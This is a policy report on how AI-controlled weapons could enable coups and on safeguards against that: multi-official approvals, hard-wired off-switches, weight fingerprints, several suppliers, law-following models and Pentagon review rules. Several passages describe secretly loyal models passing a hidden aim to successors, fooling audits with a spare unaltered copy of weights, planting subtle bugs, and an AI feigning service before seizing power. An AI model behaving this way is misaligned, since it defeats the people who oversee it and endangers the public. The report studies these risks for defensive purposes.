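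Such a requirement is hard to write. The Moscow plotters announced that Gorbachev was ill and that the vice-president had taken over, as the constitution allowed. A robot built to obey the lawful acting president would have had to find out that Gorbachev was healthy and being held prisoner before it could refuse the plotters' orders. Forethought expects AI systems to have less context than people and to be easier to mislead, for example with false reports about recent events.

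A plotter with a copy of the robots' model could also use other AI systems to search in private for a legal argument that the robots would accept, trying one wording after another. If one wording in 10,000 works, the sampling formula used for warheads gives him a 95 per cent chance of finding one in 30,000 tries. He could then use it on every robot with the same model. A human officer might hear a strange legal argument only once, dismiss it and ask a colleague about it.

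Armies also have a sound reason to prefer obedient machines, because people can die if a robot wrongly refuses a lawful order in battle. Military AI today follows instructions and leaves the operator to judge whether they are legal. Forethought expects heads of state to argue that, as commanders-in-chief, they are entitled to the machines' obedience. It also expects a war or crisis to cut short any debate about this.

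Outsiders may never see the rules the army adopts. Forethought notes that much government use of AI is secret, that legislatures often lack the access and staff to examine it, and that contracts often bar AI companies from keeping any data. Anthropic, for example, could not see what the Pentagon did with Claude.

### A loyalty planted long before the purchase

A secret loyalty could give control of the machines to someone outside the chain of command. Forethought considers an executive at a leading AI company the most likely to plant one, though an official, a senior employee or a foreign government could also do so.

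The executive would begin inside the company, long before any army was involved. As AI systems took over researchers' work, fewer people would notice what the systems were doing. The executive could then order the systems to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models would help to build their successors and pass the loyalty on. If an army bought a fifth-generation product, the executive might have given his only incriminating order years earlier.

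An inspection at purchase would come too late to catch that order. Inspectors could ask for the training data and code, but disloyal models would have helped prepare both. Ken Thompson's compiler worked in the same way, copying its hidden password into every new compiler it built.

Auditors would have to rule out a hidden aim in the purchased model and in every model that helped to design, train or test it. The AuditBench experiments showed that auditors cannot yet do this reliably even for a single model.

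Testing the purchased model and finding nothing wrong might not be enough. If the army examined its weapons more closely than it examined the AI that designed them, a disloyal design AI could leave the weapon's own model alone and put a subtle bug in the software around it. Buying from several arms manufacturers would not help if they all used the same company's AI to design their products.

The problem is worse when one developer is far ahead of the rest. Auditors would then have weaker AI tools than the models they were inspecting, and might not know the latest techniques for hiding an aim. The developer could also withhold its data and weights on grounds of commercial secrecy or national security. It might then be the only organisation able to inspect its own product, and the executive under suspicion would be in charge of the inspection. Crypto AG's customers were in a similar position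 when they found weaknesses in their cipher machines and let the company repair them.

In 2025 Forethought judged that planting a secret loyalty in a prominent model without anyone noticing would be very difficult, because the work would involve many people. It expected this protection to weaken as AI does more of the work.

### Hacking many weapons at once

Weapons that obey the right people and have no hidden aim could still be hacked. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a president with exclusive access to the best hacking tools disables some of the army's autonomous systems and uses the rest to impose martial law.

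Trials that measure how well a weapon works for its authorised users do not test whether anyone else can take control of it. Security testers would have to rule that out, even for techniques that no one has used before, and check again after every update.

AI models have become much better at such attacks during 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a test on a simulated company network. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised on the design, and the institute left no deliberate way in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 runs without human help, at a median cost of about $168. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of the runs that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July,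 failed every time.

Twelve successes in 12 runs give 95 per cent confidence that GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on this network is above 78 per cent, since 0.78^12 is about 0.05. The institute was struck that the Astra models got in by forming and testing hypotheses and building their own tools, which it had not seen models do on its networks before.

The test had several limits. No security team was watching for intruders, so the result does not show whether the models could have avoided detection. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. A mistake in the set-up gave the models more internal access than the institute had intended, though no passwords. The institute had also switched off OpenAI's safeguards against hacking, which matters much less for a plotter who runs the company than for members of the public, who cannot switch them off. The institute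 still calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models can probably do more than the test required.

AI has had less success against harder targets. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware, and its paper *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 39 per cent of the hard ones and none in the top category, "Elite".

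Neither test involved a weapon. Military systems are not necessarily secure, even if they use separate networks and encrypted radio links. Congress's auditors reported in 2018 that Pentagon testers had found serious security weaknesses in nearly all the weapons under development that they examined between 2012 and 2017.

A plotter would also have to control many systems at once. If an army had ten types of autonomous weapon with unrelated software, and a hacker had a one in two chance of taking over each type, the chance of taking over all ten would be 0.5^10, or about one in 1,000. If all ten shared a flawed component, the chance could be as high as one in two. Forethought worries that armies in a hurry will reuse the same AI-written software in most of their systems.

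The study's scenario also depends on a few people having far better hacking tools than everyone else. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical", its highest risk category for hacking. According to Thesis9, OpenAI offers a version with fewer restrictions only to approved security specialists, whose use it monitors. This keeps the tool away from criminals, but it also lets the company's managers decide who can use it for attack or defence. Anthropic also has models that are good at hacking, so OpenAI's managers do not have a monopoly.

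### A force built in secret

A plotter could acquire his own weapons instead of using the army's. Forethought suggests that a head of state could abuse purchasing procedures to equip a personal guard. In another scenario, an AI company becomes rich enough to run its own factories and robots. When the government tries to break it up, its chief executive orders the robots to make thousands of tiny drones and uses them against the country's leaders.

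Inspectors would have no weapon to test, because the plotter would not submit one. They would have to find every factory that could make weapons, work out what each could produce within a few weeks, and trace where its products went. They could not rely much on a factory's declared purpose, since a factory that makes delivery drones may be able to make armed ones. Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty with plants that enrich uranium for power stations, and they deal with it partly by accounting for the uranium. Inspectors of drone factories could try to track explosives, motors and chips, but most of these have many civilian uses.

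The number of drones in this scenario is realistic, since Ukraine made more than a million small drones in 2024. Hundreds of companies and their workers took part in that effort, whereas the study assumes that AI will do both the design and the manufacturing, so no worker could report it. The study predicts that a single AI project will contribute more thinking to military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade.

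Producing a working weapon takes testing as well as thinking. Even General Atomics, which has long experience with autopilots, lost a YFQ-42A because of a mistake in a new one. A coup plotter's engineers would make such mistakes too, and would need flight trials to find them. Trials are hard to hide, and a plotter who skipped them would be risking his life on untested weapons.

A coup leader would also have to verify that the machines were loyal to him. Forethought recognises that AI might pretend to serve the plotters and help them take power, then seize it from them.

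### What exists in December 2026

| Route | What exists | What the argument assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Command structure | Uncrewed jets in production, for which a person is to decide on every weapon release | Armed machines that can replace soldiers and take orders from one person |
| Secret loyalty | Experimental models with planted aims, and eight suppliers cleared for the Pentagon's most secret networks | Models that pursue a hidden aim flexibly, pass it on and get through military checks |
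| Hacking | Models that can take over a simulated company network with automated security controls but no security team on watch | Control of many defended military systems at once |
| Secret build-up | Drone factories that depend on workers and outside suppliers | Factories that can design and make weapons with hardly any people |

Some weapons already choose their own targets. Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, circles over an area and dives onto any enemy radar it detects. But a force that seizes a capital also has to guard ministries, arrest people and control crowds, and no autonomous system can do all of that.

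Ground robots are beginning to take over some of the fighting. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv with only drones and ground robots. People steered these machines from a distance, and any operator could have refused. Remote control may still make refusal less likely, because operators do not stand in front of the crowd, unlike the tank crews in Moscow.

### Objections and replies

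Armies are slow to adopt new weapons, which could give governments time to prepare. The US Air Force's new uncrewed jets have only just gone into production, and they would be little use for occupying a parliament. Forethought replies that competition between armies will speed up adoption, especially once AI does most of the research, and that a war could lead to rushed purchases. The evidence so far is mixed, since the Pentagon has been cautious with autonomous weapons but is in a hurry to adopt new language models.

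That difference matters because plotters could also use AI that only gives advice. In another of the study's scenarios, most officers consult the same AI adviser. Plotters hack it and use it to tell all these officers at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. The Moscow plotters had to rely on a press conference to send such a message. On Singh's account of coups, sending it through the adviser could help plotters more than having another battalion.

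Human troops will remain for a long time, and they could resist a robot force. According to the study, however, most of them would only have to stay in barracks for a coup to succeed, as in past coups, and a plotter could disable the machines that might otherwise fight against it. This argument is good if the coup is quick and the situation confused, but weaker if officers know about the robot force in advance and have planned for its misuse.

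Civilians can also refuse to cooperate with a coup. In March 1920 a naval brigade occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor, and the regular army refused to fire on the brigade. But workers went on strike, civil servants ignored Kapp's orders and the central bank would not give him money. He gave up within five days. Forethought expects that AI could eventually replace strikers and officials too, but that would take far more automation than deploying a few hundred armed robots.

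Forethought accepts that methods for detecting secret loyalties may improve as fast as methods for concealing them. Auditors could test a model in an enormous number of situations and study its activations, and planting a loyalty might leave clear traces in the training data. Forethought is more worried about whether auditors will have models as good as the developer's and full access to the data. Better detection methods will not solve that problem, because a company or government can deny access to the best auditors.

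Another objection is that an elected leader may not need autonomous weapons to seize power. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but coups have become rarer, and concern has shifted to leaders who win office legally and then remove the limits on their power one by one. Forethought agrees that AI could help such leaders even if no army used it.

One way is to enforce ordinary laws selectively. A tax authority might find irregularities in 100,000 returns a year but have the staff to investigate only 1,000. With cheap AI investigators, it could investigate all of them, or only those of opposition donors. Each investigation might be lawful and its findings correct, so testing the software's accuracy would not reveal the bias. An auditor could detect it by comparing how often the authority investigated the government's supporters and its opponents, but would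 need access to the records.

Autonomous weapons would matter most if a leader lost an election and refused to leave office. Today, a leader in that position needs soldiers and police who are willing to hold back protesters.

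## Nuclear weapon locks and their possible equivalents for AI

Armed forces have long had to guard against the people who hold their most dangerous weapons. In the 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that keep a weapon from working until someone enters the correct code. Its two-person rule also forbids anyone to handle or launch a nuclear weapon alone. Neither measure requires knowing who is loyal, and several proposals for military AI try to copy that advantage.

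### Why the United States locked its weapons

In late 1960, members of Congress toured bases in Western Europe where allied aircraft carried American nuclear bombs. Harold Agnew, a scientist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, went with them. At a West German airfield, he found that the German pilots had virtual control of the bombs, which a young American soldier was guarding. Burr (2014), in *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety*, recounts that Agnew asked the soldier what he would do if the pilots took off without permission. The soldier was unsure, so Agnew told him to shoot at the bombs.

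Crews kept the nuclear core of early bombs separate until shortly before use, but by the 1960s designers were building weapons with the core already installed. According to The National Interest's *When to Shoot a Nuclear Bomb With Your Gun*, this made the weapons ready sooner but increased the danger that a renegade general could use one. France had a similar scare in April 1961, when generals in Algeria rebelled against President de Gaulle while a nuclear device stood ready for a test in the Sahara. The French set it off during the revolt, reportedly to keep it from the rebels.

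In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered locks for all American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO (White House, *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160*, 1962). His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had listed four things a lock might achieve, each technically harder than the one before. It might stop a single deranged person, meet the legal requirement of American control, stop American or allied troops from using a weapon without permission in a crisis, or make a stolen weapon useless. Wiesner thought the available locks would help against a deranged person and against unauthorized use by troops. He did not think any lock could make a stolen weapon completely useless unless the weapon destroyed itself when someone tampered with it.

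### How the locks and the two-person rule work

Designers in 1961 planned to put a small receiver deep inside the weapon, with a cable to a socket on the outside. A switch in the receiver would interrupt the circuits that arm the weapon until the user plugged in a device and entered the right code. The crew would still have to arm and launch the weapon in the usual way. A thief would have to take the weapon apart to bypass the switch.

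Early locks used four digits, so a thief who entered one code every ten seconds could try all 10,000 in about 28 hours. Later locks use six or twelve digits and disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. If a six-digit lock allowed ten attempts, the thief's chance of guessing the code would be one in 100,000. Some later weapons also disable themselves if anyone tries to cut around the lock, and then have to go back to the factory.

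Under the two-person rule, the two officers who crew an American missile control centre must together give what Air Force Global Strike Command calls a "launch vote". If one officer in 1,000 would launch without orders and crews were formed at random, both officers would be willing in one crew in a million. But if a willing officer could persuade or force one partner in ten to go along, about one crew in 5,000 would be dangerous.

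The two-person rule offered little protection against two people who colluded. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, told Burr that two crew members could have composed a valid launch order that could have gone out to the entire missile force.

### A slow adoption

Wiesner planned to have the NATO locks in place by August 1964, at a cost of about $23 million. The project received the highest national priority in March 1963, according to The President and the Bomb's *Document Library*. But when two NATO members, apparently Greece and Turkey, began fighting in 1974, the US defence secretary learned that many of the smaller weapons still had no locks. Installing the remaining locks took two more years.

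Much of the resistance came from officers who feared that a lock would stop them from firing when they had to. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could improve both safety and readiness. Officials changed the name from "prescribed" to "permissive" action links, which sounded less restrictive. Wiesner answered that headquarters could give the code to the American custodian in the field if necessary. The weapon would then be as ready as it had been before the lock was added, but it would also lose the lock's protection.

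The Air Force may have done something similar at home. Blair (2015) maintains that until 1977 crews had to set the unlocking panel for Minuteman missiles to 00000000, a code they all knew. The Pentagon told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code to enable a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). If Blair is right, the lock gave no protection against the missiles' own crews.

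A disloyal pilot cannot use a bomb with a working lock, so the sentry no longer has to judge the pilot's intentions. The lock does not protect against disloyalty in whoever controls the codes. Sandia Lab News describes the locks as a practical way to improve presidential control. The same kind of lock on an army's robots would stop a mutinous colonel, but it would suit a president who wanted to be the only person the robots obeyed. A safeguard against coups therefore has to restrict the people at the top as well.

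### Approval by several officials

Forethought suggests that large groups of autonomous weapons should need approval from several people before acting on an order, with more approvals for bigger changes of objective. A court might also be able to veto unlawful orders. These checks would block a coup by one person at the top of the command structure. Each official could approve an order with a secret digital key, and ordinary code in the weapon could check the approvals before passing the order to the AI model.

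Choosing how many approvals to require involves the same compromise as the nuclear locks. Suppose each official has a 10 per cent chance of being out of reach and a 10 per cent chance of supporting a plot, and that these chances are independent.

| Approvals needed | Chance of reaching enough officials for a lawful order | Chance that enough officials support a plot |
|---|---|---|
| One official | 90% | 10% |
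| All three of three | 73% | 0.1% |
| Any three of five | 99% | 0.9% |

Requiring approval from any three of five people looks like the best choice here, but contacting them still takes time. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, discusses decisions that soldiers must make in under 90 seconds. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes a legal minimum decision time before autonomous weapons may attack people. This would give officials a chance to object, but a long minimum could be fatal under missile attack. An army could approve some defensive actions in advance, for a stated area and number of hours.

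A plotter could get around the rule by splitting a large operation into small ones, such as sending 500 robots to the capital in 25 groups of 20. To prevent this, the code would have to count all the machines under one person's orders. A president could also replace officials who refuse. In October 1973 Richard Nixon ordered the prosecutor investigating Watergate to be fired. The attorney general and his deputy refused and left office, and the next official in line carried out the order. Some of the approvers therefore have to be people the president cannot dismiss.

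### Command divided among officers

An army could also keep its existing ranks and put each junior officer in charge of a small group of robots. A general would then need those officers to move a large force, and any of them might refuse. If each commanded 20 robots, a plotter who needed 500 would have to win over 25 officers. A hacker who stole one officer's key would control only 20 robots.

Dividing control of drones among many officers gives up some of the advantage of automation in combat. A thousand drones may fight best as one coordinated swarm, and 50 officers would struggle to direct them that way. If an officer dies, someone else has to be able to take over that officer's group quickly, and a plotter could abuse the takeover procedure.

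Naunihal Singh's study of coups found that officers join a coup they expect to succeed, so divided command could also fail for this reason. And the division exists only in a list of which key commands which machine. An administrator could reassign 500 robots with one update, without having to persuade them as a general would have to persuade soldiers to change their allegiance. Changes to the list should therefore need several approvals too.

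### An off-switch outside the model

Forethought proposes fitting autonomous weapons with a hard-coded switch that lets people shut them down remotely without relying on a neural network to behave as intended. A separate circuit could cut power to the firing mechanism when it received a coded signal. This would work against machines with a secret loyalty, because the model would have no part in the shutdown. It would also work against hacked machines if the hacker had not reached the switch.

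A permissive action link keeps a nuclear weapon disabled until someone enters a code. A machine with an off-switch works by default, so to stop it from aiding a coup, someone has to recognise the coup in time and get a signal through, even though the plotter may be jamming the radio. Engineers could instead make each machine stop unless it receives a new authorisation every six hours. However, an enemy could then disable a whole army by jamming its communications for six hours, and a coup may succeed before the last authorisation expires. An army might reasonably require hourly authorisation near the capital in peacetime and allow much longer periods at the front.

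The off-switch could also help a plotter. In Forethought's hacking scenario, the president disables some of the army's machines and uses the rest. Someone who held every off-switch could do that without hacking. Different people should therefore hold the switches for different units. The army should also avoid having the same AI design the weapon and its off-switch, since a disloyal AI could leave a flaw in both. The switch can be simple enough for engineers to verify its code formally.

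### Fingerprints of the weights

A fingerprint is a hash of the model's weights, and it changes if anyone alters even one weight. Forethought recommends taking the fingerprint immediately after training, saving it in several safe places and checking regularly that it still matches. This would reveal whether an official had later replaced the weights to add a secret loyalty, or a hacker had altered them.

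Checking the software's fingerprint before a machine starts has small drawbacks in combat. Damage to a memory chip could change one weight out of billions without noticeably affecting the machine, and a strict check would still keep it from starting. Every legitimate update also needs a new fingerprint and someone to approve it. This could delay an urgent correction, like the Patriot software correction that reached Dhahran a day too late.

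A hash of a model's weights taken after training does not protect against a loyalty planted during training, because the disloyal model would still match it. A tampered machine could also report the old hash. Inspectors can make this harder by sending the machine a random number to combine with the weights before calculating the hash, so that it cannot reuse an earlier answer. But the machine could keep an unaltered copy of the weights for inspections and run the altered ones. To rule this out, inspectors need hardware they trust to show which file is running.

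### Several suppliers

Buying weapons from several companies is meant to keep a secret loyalty in one model from affecting the entire force, but the companies may depend on the same AI developer.

Suppose, for illustration, that an army buys 300 drones from each of three firms, and that each developer's model has a 5 per cent chance of containing a secret loyalty. If the firms use models from three different developers, and the chances are independent, the chance that all three models are compromised is 1 in 8,000 (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05). If all three firms build on one developer's model, the chance that every drone is compromised is 1 in 20, because a secret loyalty in that model would reach all of them.

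| Compromised drones | Three developers | One developer |
|---|---|---|
| At least 300 | 14.3% | 5% |
| At least 600 | 0.7% | 5% |
| All 900 | 0.01% | 5% |

Using three developers instead of one makes it much less likely that the whole force is compromised, but almost three times as likely that some of it is. The average number of compromised drones is 45 with one developer or three. Using three therefore helps only if one developer's 300 drones are too few for a coup, or if the other 600 would stop them. Past coups have succeeded with small forces while the rest of the army stood by. An army should therefore keep each developer's share of the force near the capital small, and plan how the other machines would respond.

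The army could easily overlook that three firms' products share a model, because the contracts, factories and test results would all be separate. A firm may build on another company's model, as EdgeRunner does with one from OpenAI. Buyers would have to ask each firm which model its product came from, which models produced the training data and which AI wrote the surrounding software. Forethought wants several AI projects to supply both the AI that pilots the weapons and the AI that designs them.

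This safeguard has the greatest drawbacks when one developer is well ahead, because the army would have to put weaker models into two-thirds of its drones. The army would also have to test three models and make sure that drones from different firms could fight together.

### Models that refuse unlawful orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for training AI to refuse illegal orders. It argues that AI agents in government should obey core parts of constitutional and criminal law, and serve their superiors only within those limits. It uses the term "AI henchman" for an agent that breaks the law whenever doing so helps its superior.

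In one scenario from O'Keefe and colleagues, set in 2032, a president who is behind in the polls secretly orders a team of military AI agents to assassinate an opponent. The agents hack the opponent's self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. A human soldier would have a legal duty to disobey the order and could go to prison for carrying it out. Prison cannot deter a program, so they want designers to build in respect for the law. Their argument draws on the law of agency, which *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) discusses. Under that law, people who act for someone else remain accountable for their own crimes.

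Refusal would block a coup by a leader whom the machines would otherwise obey. If a developer's models refused to help, that could also hinder someone trying to plant a secret loyalty or build weapons in secret. The other five safeguards would do little against a secret arsenal, because the plotter would leave them out of his own machines. He could also try to undo the training that makes a model refuse.

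Earlier scholars doubted the idea because they assumed that programmers would have to translate every law into code, but language models can read the law as written. GPT-4, released in 2023, applied legal rules correctly 82 per cent of the time in one set of tests, and models have improved greatly since.

Commanders have good reason to object that they need predictable obedience. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from a Pentagon institute in Hawaii, points out that the law of war requires commanders to reasonably foresee the effects of their weapons. Suppose an army gives its robots 100,000 orders in a war, ten of them unlawful, and the model misjudges 1 per cent of orders. The robots would probably refuse all ten unlawful orders, but also about 1,000 lawful ones. Commanders would soon demand a way to override refusals, and a plotter could use it too.

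A model may misjudge the law for several reasons. According to Schieman's *LAWS and the Law* (2022), legal rules differ in kind, the meaning of their words varies, and applying them takes reasoning about the whole situation. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that many laws also depend on a person's intent, a concept that is hard to apply to AI. The law also differs between countries. According to Pollard, American soldiers may disobey only clearly unlawful orders, while German orders must also respect human dignity and serve a military purpose.

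Holland Michel objects in *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons* that a commander whose weapon blocks an unlawful attack has not chosen to obey the law. This is a serious problem for laws that rely on commanders' own judgement, but it matters less for preventing a coup, where the aim is to stop the attack whatever the commander intended.

Limiting refusal to a narrow class of orders would answer much of the practical objection. Grimal and Pollard, in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, consider machines that refuse orders that appear manifestly unlawful. Forethought tentatively suggests that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, leaving human troops to deal with any domestic revolt. Such a rule would do little to hinder operations in a foreign war. If only 100 of the 100,000 orders concerned domestic targets, the same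 1 per cent error rate would produce about one mistake. A plotter might still get around the rule by making the machines misidentify protesters as foreign soldiers.

The law itself may also be in dispute. A US president can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, and O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether the branch's AI should have to accept them. A president planning a coup could declare the order lawful if the AI had to accept such interpretations, but a model free to reject them could overrule the elected government.

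O'Keefe and colleagues consider having the model predict how a court would rule, but many questions about presidential power never reach a court. They also worry that a single judge could change the behaviour of every law-following machine at once, and suggest sending such disputes to a panel of randomly chosen judges. Forethought warns that even a committee could stage a coup if the machines deferred to it completely. Human soldiers would probably not support a supreme court that baselessly claimed the powers of the president and the legislature, but machines trained to accept all its rulings would enforce the claim.

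## How the Pentagon approves AI and autonomous weapons

Off-switches and approval rules protect a country only if someone requires them and checks that each weapon complies. In the United States, the main rules for autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012, and the current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect in January 2023. The directive sets conditions for building and using such weapons, but US policy does not ban them, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes.

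The directive's central condition is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that this does not require a person in the loop for each attack. A commander who studies an area, decides to release a weapon there and lets it find its own targets can meet the condition. In June 2026 a Pentagon official cited the directive as maintaining that "a human operator has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. That may describe how the armed forces have used their weapons so far, but the directive does not require it.

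### Which weapons need senior approval

Under the directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A missile sent to hit a particular column of tanks is semi-autonomous even if it steers itself. A missile sent into an area to hit any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because the operator has selected a type of target rather than particular tanks.

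Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the under secretaries for policy and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check the design and the test plans. The weapon must stay within the area and time the commander intends, and if it can't, it must stop or request instructions.

The weapon is reviewed again before it enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. The reviewers need results from tests under realistic conditions, including enemy action. They also check that trained operators can switch the weapon's functions off and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves. A later version with a substantially different algorithm, set of targets or operating environment may need both reviews again.

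Four kinds of weapon are exempt from these reviews:

| Exempt from senior review | Example |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode | A homing missile fired at an aircraft the pilot has chosen |
| Supervised weapons that defend a staffed base, ship or vehicle against sudden or massed attacks, and fire only at objects | A gun that shoots down rockets aimed at a base |
| Supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and fire only at objects | A gun that protects a robot boat from drones |
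| Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects | A jammer that disables drones |

A Patriot battery guarding a base against missiles appears to fit the second row. In 2003, Patriots killed three airmen whose aircraft were mistaken for missiles. The exemption depends on what the weapon is intended to hit, so it can cover a weapon whose main danger is misidentifying its target.

The Air Force's new uncrewed jets may also be exempt from the reviews, because they count as semi-autonomous if a person really does decide on every weapon release. They would need the reviews if they also had a mode that let them choose targets themselves.

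The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) called this a significant loophole. Congress has since passed a provision on notification of such waivers (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*).

The public does not know how often the reviews happen. According to Breaking Defense (2023), a spokesperson told reporters in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo one. After the 2023 revision, officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a given weapon passed a review, received a waiver or never needed either.

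### AI products the directive does not cover

The directive applies only to weapon systems and excludes unarmed vehicles, mines and cyber tools. It therefore does not cover most of the AI that Pentagon staff use every day.

Chatbots on the GenAI.mil portal are the most widely used example. Under Secretary Emil Michael said the number of users rose from 80,000 in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026, according to ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports*. Fortune (2026) reported that he described drafting a report to Congress in five hours, when staff would have needed 200 hours. Congress oversees the Pentagon partly through such reports, so a model that slanted them could do harm even if it didn't control any weapons.

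The directive also does not cover language models that summarise intelligence. It excludes autonomous cyber capabilities, so it does not cover an AI that breaks into computer networks, even if the AI chooses its own targets.

Maven is harder to classify. It proposes targets and a person orders the strike, so it is usually classed as decision-support software. Under that classification, the directive covers the missile that hits the target but not the software that suggested it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favours a smaller update of the existing definitions. If Maven counted as a weapon, the directive's testing rules would apply to it, and if it had an autonomous mode, it could also need the senior reviews.

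A software instruction that took effect in September 2026 also covers some of these products. It treats code written by AI as "unverified input", according to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026). A person must approve any AI-written change that affects safety or security. Teams must also record which models and important datasets they used to write or test the software. If investigators later found that one of those models had a secret loyalty, they could use the records to find the software it had helped write or test.

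### A revision due in September

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security (NSPM-11) that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is still the one to use.

Human Rights Watch (2026) wrote in March that a January AI memo had apparently dropped the requirement for human judgement. The directive still contained that requirement, and later that month the Congressional Research Service described the directive as current policy.

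Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned in a letter that a hurried revision of the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy could lead to friendly fire. He also warned that an enemy might manipulate a poorly tested weapon into causing an accident, in the hope that a country hosting American forces would close its bases to them. He gave the Pentagon until 26 June to answer his questions, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

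### Who tests the weapons

Weapons exempt from senior review must still pass developmental and operational tests run by the service that buys them. The testers must look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", test the weapon's defences against hacking, and confirm that engineers can reprogram the AI quickly. After the first operational tests, they must test any further change to make sure the safety features still work.

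Some of these rules suit hand-written software better than trained models. They require extra testing when a weapon gains new "operating states" or changes how it moves between states. If a missile's states are searching, tracking and attacking, engineers could retrain the model that recognises vehicles without changing any of them, yet the missile might now attack a vehicle it used to ignore. The new version would still need "appropriate" testing, but the directive lets testers decide how much that is. The directive also requires "sufficient confidence" in the weapon without setting a maximum error rate.

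DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, sets standards for operational tests and judges whether the programmes it oversees have met them. It reports to both Congress and the secretary of defense, which gives it some independence from the officials who buy the weapons.

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office writes the guidance on testing AI. Its framework separates tests of the model alone, of the model within the larger system, of people working with the system, and of the whole system in the field. For software that proposes targets, testers would first measure how accurately the model labels images. They would then check that the software passes on the right coordinates, see whether analysts notice mistakes, and finally test whether a unit using it attacks the right targets.

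The same office is responsible for speeding up AI adoption, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. This lets testers work with developers from the start, but it also gives the office a reason to want the products to pass.

According to LawAI, a legal research institute, Congress used the defence act for fiscal year 2026 to require a standard framework for assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses. The act also requires a committee of senior officials to set policy on evaluating advanced AI and reducing its risks.

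### Cuts to the independent test office

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior executive. *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* (Schmidt and Guertin, 2025) puts the overall cut in its resources at 80 per cent. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut DOT&E's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The two figures may partly describe the same reduction, so multiplying them would be wrong.

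Schmidt and Guertin were the last two directors of the office before the cuts and have an obvious interest in defending it, but they also want its methods to change. They favour testing small updates continuously and using AI tools to coordinate tests across many laboratories. They object that the Pentagon dismissed experienced testers before such tools were reliable enough to replace them.

In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence act that would write the directive's review process into law and make DOT&E responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work against enemies who adapt. The draft would also require weapons to keep records of how they selected targets, and create a database of failures and near misses. The Arms Control Association reported over the summer that the House version contained less and that final passage was uncertain.

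### Thirty days to adopt a new model

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 requires the department to adopt leading AI models within 30 days of their release. The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive requirements for testing, contracting and hiring unless they come from a statute. The board therefore cannot waive the operational testing that US law requires for major weapon programmes before full production. The directive's testing rules are policy and could be easier to set aside, which is one reason to write them into law.

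Thirty days is enough for a lot of ordinary testing. If a new language model needs about 15,000 trials and an expert takes ten minutes to grade each answer, the grading takes about 2,500 hours. Fourteen experts could do it in 22 working days. Searching for hidden aims in that time is much harder, and the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging experiment suggests that more time might not help.

The Pentagon has also tried to speed up purchases. In July Hegseth ordered that a single manager for uncrewed systems report directly to the Pentagon's top leadership, a position his order created, according to *Under new management* (Williams, 2026). In November he reissued guidance meant to speed up the approval of counter-drone weapons, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026).

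Removing rules has not been enough to keep every project on schedule. The strategy set a July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority projects. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon missed it and did not explain where the projects stood.

### Assurance without a budget

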